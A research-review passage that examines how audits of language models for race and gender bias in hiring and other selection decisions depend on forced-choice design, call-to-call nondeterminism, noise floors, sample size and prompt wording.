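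The main weakness is the small number of résumés, all for one type of job. The error bars are also calculated as if the results for the four anti-discrimination instructions were independent, although all four used the same résumés. If the same résumés produced the same differences each time, the correct error bars would be up to twice as wide. That could make it harder to distinguish between settings, but it would not easily account for a rise from 2 points to 11. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, so they still fell short of real screening conditions.

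### Choosing between two candidates

Employers often compare applicants, which can produce much larger gaps than judging them separately. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each model then saw the same CVs with the names swapped. The CVs were AI-generated and covered 70 professions.

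Across 30,690 decisions, the 22 models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and each model's preference for women was statistically significant. The paper's overall test treats choices of women and choices of men as separate samples, although choosing one means rejecting the other. Correcting this reduces the result from 34 standard errors to about 24, which makes no practical difference.

If each choice counts as a selection, the men's rate is 43.1% and the impact ratio is about 0.76. But this design makes the 0.8 threshold easy to fail, because the two rates must add up to 100%. The ratio falls below 0.8 whenever one group wins more than 55.6% of the choices. When the models rated each CV separately on a scale of 1 to 10, women's scores were only slightly higher, a difference Rozado calls negligible.

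A forced choice can turn a near-tie into a clear preference. A model that rates two candidates equally still has to pick one, and a slight tendency to favour one name could decide the choice every time. In an extreme example from *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation*, an October 2026 study of nursing assignments, the two candidates received identical suitability scores in 99% of cases, but the models always chose the one labelled Candidate A.

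Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) extended the forced choice to promotions, university admissions, loans and other desirable outcomes. When each file included both a name and a line stating the candidate's gender, twenty models chose women 56.4% of the time, for an impact ratio of about 0.77. Removing the gender line lowered women's share to 54.1% and raised the ratio to about 0.85, which changed the result from a fail to a pass. For undesirable outcomes, such as a layoff or eviction, the models picked men slightly more often, 51.3% of the time. In the ethnicity experiments, where only names signaled ethnicity, selection rates for desirable outcomes were roughly equal.

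Forced choices don't always favour women. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi had six mid-sized open models choose between equally qualified men and women for 332,044 real Indian job advertisements. The models tended to recommend men, especially for higher-paid jobs, according to eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools 'Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles'* (2025). One of the six, Llama 3.1 8B (The Register, 2025), slightly favoured women in the audit by Gao and colleagues. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the overall tendency may not hold for every model. The study does show that the female advantage in Rozado's experiments can't be assumed for other models and labour markets.

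### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain some of the disagreement, but GPT-3.5 makes it hard to believe that they explain all of it. Three studies that tested it for both race and gender reached different conclusions:

| Study | What GPT-3.5 saw | Answer | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Short profile, no job description | Yes or no | Favoured White names | Favoured men |
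| An and colleagues | Invented résumé, job title | Score from 0 to 100 | Favoured Black women but not Black men over White men | Favoured women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real résumé, interview and job description | Summary and ratings from 1 to 5 | Favoured minority applicants | Favoured women |

The studies did not all use the same version of GPT-3.5. Gao's team dates its model to May 2023, while Gaebler's used a version from January 2024. An update could have reversed the direction of the effect. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits that used identical versions of the model. Only one found racial and gender bias, and that difference must come from the materials, the task, the analysis or chance.

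The materials could matter because a name probably has the most influence when a candidate is borderline. If the model accepts nearly every résumé in a set, a name can rarely change the answer. A name may also have more influence in a short profile with no job requirements, where the model has little other information, and less in a long interview. But two checks on GPT-3.5 count against that idea. The gaps stayed similar when Gaebler's team left out the interviews, and the pattern in the 361,000 résumés held when An's team added a full job posting. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, suggests that the direction of gender bias may also depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in job descriptions.

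Karvonen and Marks saw large effects when they changed the context and Gaebler's team did not, but the two teams made different kinds of changes. Gaebler's team reworded or trimmed a prompt that already described the job in detail, whereas Karvonen and Marks added pages about company culture to a sparse one. The studies also used different models and different answer formats. An auditor can't conclude from either study whether prompts matter in general.

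Sample size explains some of the apparent disagreement about whether bias exists. Karvonen and Marks treat gaps below 2 points as minimal, and with 111 résumés they could not have measured such gaps precisely. Most of the statistically significant race gaps in the fourteen-model audit are smaller than 2 points. Two teams with the same estimate could therefore report it differently, one as minimal bias and the other as a highly significant gap.

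Gao and colleagues calculated narrow confidence intervals, but these cover only variation between job postings. The study used one prompt and one call per profile, so the intervals don't measure how much the gap would change with different wording or repeated calls.

In Gao and colleagues' tables, GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of candidates in the race audit and 45% in the gender audit, although the stated prompt and temperature were the same. They don't explain the 32-point difference. Names alone are unlikely to account for it, since no name effect in either audit exceeded 6 points, so something else about the runs may have changed. The difference matters because a 3-point gap between groups would pass the four-fifths rule at a 45% callback rate but fail it at 13%.

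## Does asking the same question again change the verdict?

Random variation between calls to the model can't explain the 32-point difference between GPT-oss-120b's callback rates in Gao's two audits. Each audit covered tens of thousands of profiles, so random changes in individual answers would almost entirely cancel out. But most audits are far smaller. In an audit of a few dozen profiles, a handful of changed answers can turn a pass into a failure.

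### Why identical requests get different answers

At temperatures above zero, the model draws its answer at random. The computer generates these draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of draws. In practice, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed often aren't enough to get the same answer every time, though *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes a common assumption that they are.

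The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of additions to compute the probabilities for each piece of text.

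The order of those additions depends on how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. A request sent at a quiet moment may therefore get slightly different probabilities from the same request sent at a busy one, and the user can't see or control this. If a server received the same batch again, it would return the same answers. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large calculation 1,000 times on the same processor and got exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against the common explanation that the differences come from processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order.

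These rounding differences are usually tiny, and at temperature zero they change the answer only when the two most likely options are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 99%, rounding won't change its answer.

Long answers are more likely to vary between runs, because they contain more near-ties between possible next words and one changed word can affect everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the problem was especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. The lab then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 replies matched. The change slowed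 a test job from 26 seconds to 42, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls the random draws but not the rounding or the batching. Fixing the seed also hides the variation from the draws without removing it. Suppose a model has a 55% probability of outputting yes for a borderline applicant. An auditor who always uses the same seed might get a yes every time, while an employer using another seed gets a no. The audit would look repeatable, but its verdict would depend partly on an arbitrary choice of seed.

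### How often the answers change

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in medical decisions. They ran sixteen invented patient cases through a model ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per case, such as whether to admit the patient. For their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its rate.

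The rate also depended on the question. Haiku's runs disagreed 2.2% of the time about moving a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% of the time about whether to flag caution over controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for the second decision, so some of that variation may come from the vague question. A hiring prompt about whether a candidate is a "good fit" could have the same problem.

Lowering the temperature greatly reduced the disagreement but didn't always eliminate it. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer gave the same decisions in all five runs, and the fourth's disagreement rate fell by 89%. GPT-oss-20b, which they reached through a commercial service, still gave conflicting decisions 2.3% of the time at zero, compared with about 10% at a temperature of 1. That difference between local and hosted models fits the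 batching explanation, but one hosted model is weak evidence.

*AgentFairBench*, which shares two authors with that study, found a similar contrast. Llama 3.1 8B, run locally at temperature zero, gave the same score on 97.3% of repeated requests. Three hosted Claude models did so on only 35% to 56%. The researchers couldn't set the temperature for the Claude models, so most of their variation probably comes from random sampling.

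The November 2026 hiring audit *Can AI Judge You?* used many more repeats. It tested four open-weight models on 210 invented résumés for 14 jobs, sending each résumé to each model 20 times at temperature zero, for 16,800 evaluations. The researchers repeated the calls to account for variation, but they report averages over the 20 calls, not the spread of individual answers. For example, MiniMax-M3's average score for one software engineering résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when they removed three required qualifications.

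Without that spread, some of the audit's results are hard to interpret. In a separate experiment with Indian surnames, the researchers found no significant overall link between a surname's caste association and the score, but they picked out some large individual gaps. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the same surgeon's résumé 30 under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. The two scores might have differed nearly as much if both résumés had the same name. With 80 names for each résumé, a search for the biggest gaps will also turn up the noisiest answers.

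### Why six names differ more than two calls

To tell whether names affect the verdict, an auditor has to compare the spread between groups with the noise floor, the spread that call-to-call variation alone would produce. AgentFairBench's main contribution is showing how easily that comparison goes wrong.

The study used 48 invented profiles: 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. Each profile had six matched versions, with White, Black and Hispanic names for men and women. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts asked for a decision in up to five ways, from deciding directly to imagining a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. Every call returned a yes or no and a score, which for job candidates ran from 0 to 100. The researchers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026, with two or three replicates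 of most, and reported results for 34 combinations of model, task and instruction.

Suppose a model ignores names, and its score for a candidate varies from call to call with a standard deviation of 5 points. Two calls with the same name will differ by 5.6 points on average. If the auditor instead makes one call under each of six names, the highest and lowest scores will differ by 12.7 points on average. The gap is larger even though the names have no effect, because each extra score can widen the range but never narrow it.

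The general formula follows from asking how likely the range is to cover a given point x. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is no higher than x. The range of k scores covers x unless all k scores fall below it, which has probability F(x)ᵏ, or all fall above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))ᵏ. Adding up the chance of coverage over every x gives the average range:

average range = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

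For normally distributed scores, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 1.128 standard deviations for two scores and 2.534 for six, a ratio of 2.25. Yes-or-no decisions behave similarly. If a model says yes to an applicant 10% of the time whatever the name, two calls disagree 18% of the time, and six calls are not unanimous 47% of the time. The table gives the inflation for other numbers of groups when there is no true difference between them.

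| Groups compared | Score spread, relative to two calls | Non-unanimous decisions, relative to two calls, at a 50% yes rate | Same, at a 10% yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 1.94 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 2.00 | 3.62 |

An earlier draft of AgentFairBench made this error. It divided the spread across six groups by the difference between two runs, got about 2.4, and treated the result as evidence of substantial disparity. A model that ignored names would have scored about 2.25. The revised paper also reports a "measured" inflation of 2.2461, but the researchers calculated that figure from the same constants as the theorem, so it doesn't independently confirm the theorem, though the theorem doesn't depend on it.

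The researchers corrected the noise floor so that it and the observed spread are both based on six scores. For each profile, they measured how much scores from repeated calls with the same name varied around their average. They then simulated six scores with only that variation, subtracted the lowest from the highest, and averaged the result over the profiles. Dividing the observed spread by the simulated one gives a ratio that should be close to 1 if names have no effect. They used a separate noise level for each profile because pooling low-noise and high-noise profiles would make the floor too high.

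The correction removed most of the apparent disparity. Of 40 combinations, including some that the researchers later replaced with larger samples, 32 were above the noise floor under the old method and 10 under the new one. Several of those 10 came from Llama, which gave such similar answers when asked the same question again that its noise floor was close to zero and the ratio meant little.

Among the 23 main results with a stable floor, the median ratio was 0.88, and 11 of the ratios were reliably below 1. Even a model that ignored the names shouldn't produce that many low ratios, so the new floor may still be somewhat too high. If so, this method would miss some real effects.

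### Shuffling the labels

A small but consistent effect can also be hard to detect when scores vary widely. If having a White male name lowers every candidate's score by two points while ordinary noise spreads six scores over 12 points, the effect will hardly change the spread. AgentFairBench therefore also tests whether the same groups repeatedly score high or low.

If names don't matter, a profile's six scores could have gone to the six groups in any order. The researchers shuffled the group labels within each profile, recalculated each group's average, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest averages. They did this 10,000 times for each combination. If few shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one, the groups probably differed. Shuffling within profiles avoids comparing strong candidates with weak ones, and the test doesn't require normally distributed scores or a noise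 floor.

Shuffling labels can't change the highest or lowest score for a profile. A test that recalculates the average spread within profiles after each shuffle would therefore get the same number every time and could never detect a difference.

After a correction for multiple tests, four of the 34 combinations showed a significant difference. All four were hiring decisions:

| Model | Instruction | Corrected p-value |
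|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Decide directly | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decide directly | 0.005 |
| Claude Fable | Imagined debate | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet | Imagined debate | 0.042 |

White male names had the lowest average score in all four cases, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group, but none of the four spreads was clearly above the noise floor. Llama showed the reverse in two cases, one in hiring and one in lending, where the spread was clearly above the floor but the shuffling test found no consistent order among the groups.

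The agreement among all four results is weaker evidence about direction than it seems, because the results aren't independent. All the models saw the same profiles and the same 30 names, five for each group. The shuffling test shows that the groups differ but doesn't identify which group is responsible. Two further hiring results, both from Haiku, just missed significance. One put White men lowest, and the other put Black men lowest, with the largest gap in the study. However, when the researchers analysed the 12 original hiring profiles separately from the 12 they added later, White male names came last or second to last for every model in both sets.

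The number of significant results also depends on a choice the researchers made after seeing the data. They excluded from the correction duplicate results based on overlapping profiles. This was sensible, but under their original plan six combinations would have been significant instead of four, and a stricter correction leaves three.

Direction matters for yes-or-no decisions too. Some audits count how often a decision changes when the name changes, and compare this with how often it changes between identical calls. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that such a count barely responds to a real effect. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a yes under two names, then

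chance of different decisions = average disagreement between identical calls + (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a borderline applicant has a 50% chance of a yes under one name and a 60% chance under the other. Identical calls would disagree 49% of the time on average, and calls under different names 50% of the time, so a ten-point effect raises the disagreement rate by only one point. The direction of the changes is much more informative, because out of every 100 pairs of calls under different names, about 30 get a yes only under the second name and 20 only under the first. McNemar's test uses that imbalance but would still need about 390 pairs for 80% power. An unmatched audit would need roughly that many applicants from each group, because matching adds little when each answer is close to a 50/50 chance.

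### The one ratio below four-fifths

Claude Sonnet deciding directly on job candidates was the combination that failed the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.774. It judged 24 profiles twice for each group, which gave 48 decisions per group. It selected the candidate in 24 decisions (50.0%) under the White male names and 31 (64.6%) under the Black female names. If all the decisions were independent, the standard error of the log ratio would be √(0.500/24 + 0.354/31), or 0.18, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 1.10, which is compatible with a severe disparity or with none.

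But the decisions weren't independent. Calling twice about each profile widens the interval, while using the same 24 profiles for both groups narrows it.

The design of the profiles gives a rough idea of the net effect. The researchers wrote eight as clear acceptances, ten as borderline and six as clear rejections. Suppose Sonnet always accepted the first kind and rejected the last. Those profiles would add 16 selections to each group, so the gap would come entirely from the borderline profiles, with 8 selections out of 20 under White male names and 15 out of 20 under Black female names. Allowing only for chance in those 20 decisions per group, the interval would shrink to about 0.62 to 0.96.

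That range excludes equal treatment but includes 0.8, so even this more favourable calculation leaves the four-fifths verdict uncertain. The calculation is also too optimistic because it doesn't adjust for White men and Black women being the lowest and highest of six groups.

### How many profiles and repeats

AgentFairBench estimates its power by simulating the shuffling test on scores in which one group has a disadvantage. It measures that disadvantage in standard deviations of call-to-call noise and treats 0.8 as a large effect and 0.5 as a moderate one.

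| Matched sets | Replicates | Calls per group | Power for a large effect | Power for a moderate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 24 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 24 | 2 | 48 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | over 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 36 | 3 | 108 | over 0.98 | 0.97 |

The hiring tests used 24 sets with two replicates, so they would nearly always detect a large effect but would miss a moderate one about a third of the time. If the difference in each of the four significant results came entirely from one group, the estimated effects would be roughly 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed other effects of that size. The four estimates may also be too high, since a study with limited power tends to reach significance when chance has inflated the estimate.

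For future audits, the researchers recommend 36 matched sets with three replicates. Fifty sets with two replicates would have the same power with slightly fewer calls, but the third replicate gives a better estimate of the noise floor, which can't be estimated at all with only one call per name. The simulation assumes that a name has the same effect on every profile. If the effect varies between profiles, the 50-set design should be better. These figures apply only to scores, not to the impact ratio.

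### When call-to-call noise matters

If a model approves an applicant half the time, two identical calls give different answers 50% of the time. That falls to 18% at an approval rate of 90%, and to 2% at 99%. Most of the noise in an audit therefore comes from a minority of borderline applications. In the medical study, 75 of 96 combinations of case and decision had the same outcome in all ten runs, so the other 21 produced all the disagreement.

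Haiku's decisions on the hiring profiles in AgentFairBench show the same pattern. It selected the clear acceptances 99.3% of the time, the borderline candidates 50.7% of the time and the clear rejections 0.2% of the time. MiniMax-M3, by contrast, shortlisted every version of the software engineering résumé in every yes-or-no call, so repeating those calls would not change the selection rate. It did this even after the researchers had removed three required qualifications and the résumé's average score had dropped by more than 12 points.

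Whether the noise changes a four-fifths verdict depends on how many of the selected applicants are borderline. A fair model might judge 100 applications from each group, always selecting 40, always rejecting 40 and deciding the other 20 at random. It then selects about 50 per group, and a rerun on the same applications fails the four-fifths rule less than once in a thousand times. If it instead always selects 5, always rejects 85 and decides 10 at random, it selects about 10 per group, and a rerun fails about 28% of the time, even though fewer decisions are random. Employers who interview few of their applicants are closer to the second case.

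When Bellibatlu and colleagues took the majority decision from five calls, disagreement on their main model fell by 39%. An employer who makes only one call per applicant uses a noisier system, which an audit based on majority votes would not describe. A consistent model can still be unfair. Llama almost never changed its answers at temperature zero, yet it produced one of the four significant differences between groups.

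The conclusions of a large audit should be more stable than its individual decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran an entire audit of loan decisions by Google's Gemma 3 12B five times, with a different seed each time. Their software proposes characteristics that might affect a decision, then tests each one on pairs of applications, using up to 2,500 loan files. It found a gender bias in all five runs and a preference for applicants with better English in four, and no two runs found biases in opposite directions. Noise in Gemma's answers may not be why the other run did not find the English preference, because the software can propose different characteristics, or different ways of testing them, each time.

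## Does rewording the prompt change the verdict?

Repeated calls measure the noise around a single prompt, but an employer who words the same question differently may get different answers. Researchers call it prompt sensitivity when a model's answers change with the prompt's wording or layout even though the task stays the same.

Rewording the prompt strongly affects benchmark bias scores, which come from test questions about stereotypes and group differences. There is less evidence about how it affects the selection decisions that a disparate-impact test requires, and the results are more mixed.

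### Bias scores under 22 layouts

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, argue that a prompt's layout can determine the result of a fairness benchmark. They tested 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two benchmarks. BBQ measures how far a model's answers lean towards stereotypes, and scores questions whose text contains the answer separately from those whose text leaves it open. Difference-Awareness measures whether a model recognises when treating groups differently is appropriate.

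The researchers kept the questions the same and changed only the layout. They presented the answer options in eleven formats, such as letters, numbers, bullets or no list, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasoning. They ran each of the 22 resulting layouts five times. For each model and question category, they calculated what share of the variance among the 110 scores came from differences between layouts rather than between repeats of the same layout. The median shares were 55% and 61% for the two BBQ scores, and 85% and 90% for the two Difference-Awareness scores.

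Some of that is chance. Even if layout had no effect, the averages of 22 groups of five runs would differ a little, and the expected share would be (22 − 1)/(110 − 1), or about 19%. A standard correction is

corrected share = 1 − (1 − observed share) × 109/88

which lowers the medians to between 44% and 88%. Layout clearly mattered, since 405 of the 442 combinations of model, category and score were still significant after a correction for multiple tests.

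But layout can account for a large share of the variance even when its effect on scores is small. The calculation includes only two sources of variation, layout and repeated calls, and each score averages 200 or 250 questions, so the repeats differ very little. If repeats vary with a standard deviation of 0.005 and layouts with one of 0.01, layout accounts for 80% of the variance, although nearly all the scores lie within a few hundredths of each other.

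The scores themselves are more informative. BBQ scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no measured bias.

| Model | BBQ category | Text contains the answer? | Score closest to zero | Score farthest from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Gender identity | Yes | +0.080 | +0.116 |
| GPT-5.5 | Age | No | +0.066 | +0.122 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gender identity | Yes | +0.116 | +0.136 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Age | No | +0.190 | +0.386 |
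| GLM 4.7 Flash | Physical appearance | Yes | −0.002 | +0.122 |

The paper's most striking figure, a 57-fold difference between layouts, comes from dividing 0.122 by a number very close to zero in the last row. If the smaller score had been −0.001, the ratio would have doubled with no practical change in the model. Where the smaller score is exactly zero, the paper lists the ratio as infinite. The difference of about 0.12 is a better measure, and it still matters because one layout shows a bias and another shows almost none.

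The sign changes need the same caution. The paper lists only the BBQ scores closest to zero and farthest from it. Whenever these two have opposite signs, the one closer to zero is within about 0.012 of it, so the pairs don't show a clear bias in one direction turning into a clear bias in the other. A larger reversal could still exist among the unlisted scores. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two listed scores never have opposite signs.

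In the four categories Tang and colleagues plot, models also routinely moved from one end of the ranking to the other. This is partly because many models score so close together on BBQ that a shift of a few hundredths can move one several places.

On Difference-Awareness, where scores run from 0 to 1, the swings were much wider. One of Gemma 2 9B's scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. The three widest swings came from Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers left these models out of a later experiment because the models needed many more retries to produce the required format, so trouble with the format may explain some of the variation. That explanation is less likely for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores still swung by as much as 0.30 and 0.25.

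Tang and colleagues conclude that researchers should instead watch how models behave in conversation. In their own experiments, they have two copies of a model discuss a question and measure whether giving one copy a demographic identity changes how readily it gives way. They use a single layout throughout, reasoning that any effect it has is the same in both conditions and cancels out.

Name-substitution audits also assume that the effect of a prompt's wording cancels out when the two groups are compared. A wording that raises both groups' selection rates by five points, for example, leaves the gap between them unchanged. But if the wording changes how much the name affects selection, the gap changes too, and the only way to detect this is to test another wording.

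### Five ways of asking whether a model agrees

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with each of 200 statements expressing stereotypes. They worded the question in five ways that mean the same thing, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" All the calls ran at a temperature of zero. The answer changed between yes and no at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement.

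That figure includes call-to-call noise, so the researchers also sent the same prompt three times for 40 of the statements. The answer changed in 6.3% of those cases. For a fair comparison, they took every possible set of three wordings for the same statements, and the answer changed in 10.5% of cases on average. Rewording therefore added about four percentage points to the roughly six caused by noise.

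We can be less certain that those four points would hold for other models. The 95% interval is 1.0 to 7.5 points if every combination of model and statement counts as independent. Treating the models as clusters, which makes sense when drawing conclusions about language models in general, widens it to −0.5 to 9.0, which includes zero. In some of the eight models, repeating an identical call changed the answer more often than rewording did.

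The overall scores give clearer evidence. The share of stereotypes a model agreed with varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings. Two identical calls gave different answers on about 4.2% of statements, or roughly eight out of 200. If those changes were equally likely in either direction, noise alone would typically spread five scores over only about 2.4 points. Rewording seems to have pushed many answers the same way, which affects a selection rate more than changes that cancel out.

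The models' ranking stayed fairly stable. Four of the wordings gave nearly the same order as the average of all five, and the fifth, which began "Taking the statement as written", moved models by at most two places.

Gan and colleagues also collected 641,600 responses to a wider set of 401 prompts, which varied the task, the tone and the model's assigned role. An audit that used one of these prompts for all 200 of its responses missed the average across 360 of them by 10.6 points, while an audit that spread 200 responses over many prompts missed it by 1.9 points. Some prompts changed more than the wording, such as by asking the model to answer as a sociologist or a military officer, so the 10.6 points overstate the effect of wording alone.

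The same problem affects an experiment by Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*. They had one model, Qwen2.5-7B, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four kinds of text, and counted how many of the texts contained stereotyped keywords. This table gives the rate for whichever of the four groups had the highest:

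| Kind of text | Highest rate in any group | Verdict if 5% is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% | flagged |
| Continuation of a story | 23% | flagged |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% | flagged |
| Human-resources memo | 4% | not flagged |

When the researchers kept the prompts fixed and changed only the random seed, the rate varied between 9.4% and 12.5%, a far smaller range. But a story and a memo are different writing tasks. The rate exceeded 5% for all four groups in the stories and for none in the memos, so the kind of text changed how often stereotypes appeared for everyone. A disparate-impact test would measure whether they appeared more often for one group than another.

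### Prompts that give the test away

Some prompts make it obvious that a test is about bias. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) looked at which pronouns six open models associated with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair. In one task, the neutral prompt asked for the word that came to mind on hearing the attribute, and the revealing prompt asked for the "gendered pronoun". Gao and Kreiss also compared questions with an instruction to plain unfinished sentences.

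For each prompt, the researchers calculated how the model divided its probability among "he", "she" and "they". They measured the change between two prompts as half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 if the division stays the same and 1 if it changes completely. Most models averaged about 0.5, so half the probability moved from one pronoun to another. Mentioning gender generally had more effect than adding an instruction, though it barely changed the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The revealing prompts consistently made "they" more likely and "he" less likely.

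Gao and Kreiss then added similar gender cues to the prompts of two published benchmarks. The bias scores changed significantly, and some reversed direction.

Asking for a gendered pronoun is a different question from asking for a word, so different answers are unsurprising. The result still matters for audits, because a prompt that draws attention to race or gender may produce more careful answers than an employer's ordinary prompt would. Gao and Kreiss think this could happen simply because models have learned from text in which questions like these usually come with careful answers, whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

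It is unclear how far this applies to hiring. Karvonen and Marks told the model not to discriminate in every prompt and still found gaps of up to 11 points. In Gaebler's audit, telling GPT-3.5 to follow EEOC guidelines made little difference.

The verdict can also depend on which model writes the test questions. In a December 2024 experiment, Zollo and colleagues had seven language models each write 1,000 hostile question templates with a blank for a group. They filled the blank with "women", put the questions to four chatbots, and counted the toxic replies. Llama 3 8B did worst overall across the seven sets of questions, but it looked like the best of the four on the set written by Mistral 7B.

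In a related test with a different group, Gemma 2 2B looked worse than the larger Gemma 2 9B when a hostile question was asked on its own, but better when the question followed a few exchanges about mathematics or health.

Zollo and colleagues also varied the guidance scale in Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator. At a low setting, the generator sexualised women of four ethnic groups to a similar degree. At higher settings, the sexualisation scores for Latina women rose sharply, while those for the other three groups barely changed. Language models have no equivalent setting in ordinary use, so this result is not evidence about the effect of temperature in a résumé screener. All of these systems are old, and none of the experiments involved a selection decision, but they are early examples of verdicts that depended on the tester's choices.

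### Tests of ability

Rewording the prompt can affect strong models much less on tests of ability. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts. The prompts were a plain request for the answer, an instruction to act as an expert instructor and work through the options step by step, and an instruction to reply with a single letter.

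| Model | Simple question | Expert instructor | Single letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, equivalence tests showed that any differences between the prompts were smaller than two points. The small Llama-based model showed no significant difference, but its answers varied too much to establish equivalence.

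On a separate test of 77 questions, that small model scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts. The difference was statistically significant and would look like strong prompt sensitivity, but it disappeared on the 1,037 questions. An auditor who tries several prompts on only a few dozen résumés could easily mistake a similar difference for real prompt sensitivity.

These results don't establish whether rewording the prompt changes hiring verdicts, because a model that gets 98% of questions right has few borderline cases where a new prompt could change the answer. A résumé screener may have many such cases, often with no correct answer.

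Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found more sensitivity. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most damaging change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Model | Paraphrasing | Typos, spacing and similar changes |
|---|---|---|
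| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The researchers ran each version once and took the worst result, so these losses include some call-to-call noise. Even so, paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by less than a point. GPT-5 was the exception, although Ku's prompt changes hardly affected it. Romanou's team ran it with minimal reasoning, so reasoning before answering may make a model less sensitive to wording, but the two studies also used different questions and changed the prompts in different ways.

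Romanou and colleagues report that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. This figure can't be compared directly with the 55% to 90% in Tang's study, because Romanou's total variance includes the differences between easy and hard questions, which Tang's calculation leaves out. Including them makes the prompt's share smaller.

### Hiring decisions

Only a few of these experiments resembled hiring. Gaebler's came closest to testing rewording alone, and GPT-3.5's race and gender gaps barely changed across four retranslated versions of the prompt. An's team found that the pattern in GPT-3.5's scores also held when they replaced a brief instruction with a full job posting.

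Neither result covers newer models or short yes-or-no prompts like Gao, Jiang and Yan's, where the instruction is a much larger part of the input.

Showing that rewording has no effect also takes a lot of data. With GPT-3.5-turbo's rate of discordant pairs, detecting a gap of 2.1 percentage points takes about 1,000 matched pairs. Detecting a 2.1-point change in the gap between two prompts takes about 2,000 pairs under each, because both gaps have sampling error. Reusing the same applications under both prompts reduces that number if the name affects the same applications each time.

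Changing a prompt's content has had larger effects than changing its phrasing. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's description of its culture, Mistral's estimated impact ratio fell from about 0.98 to 0.76. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports a similar kind of effect from changes to the job advertisement. The researchers gave six small open models candidate profiles that differed only in stated gender or race, and asked for a recommendation score from 1 to 10. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and words such as "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates.

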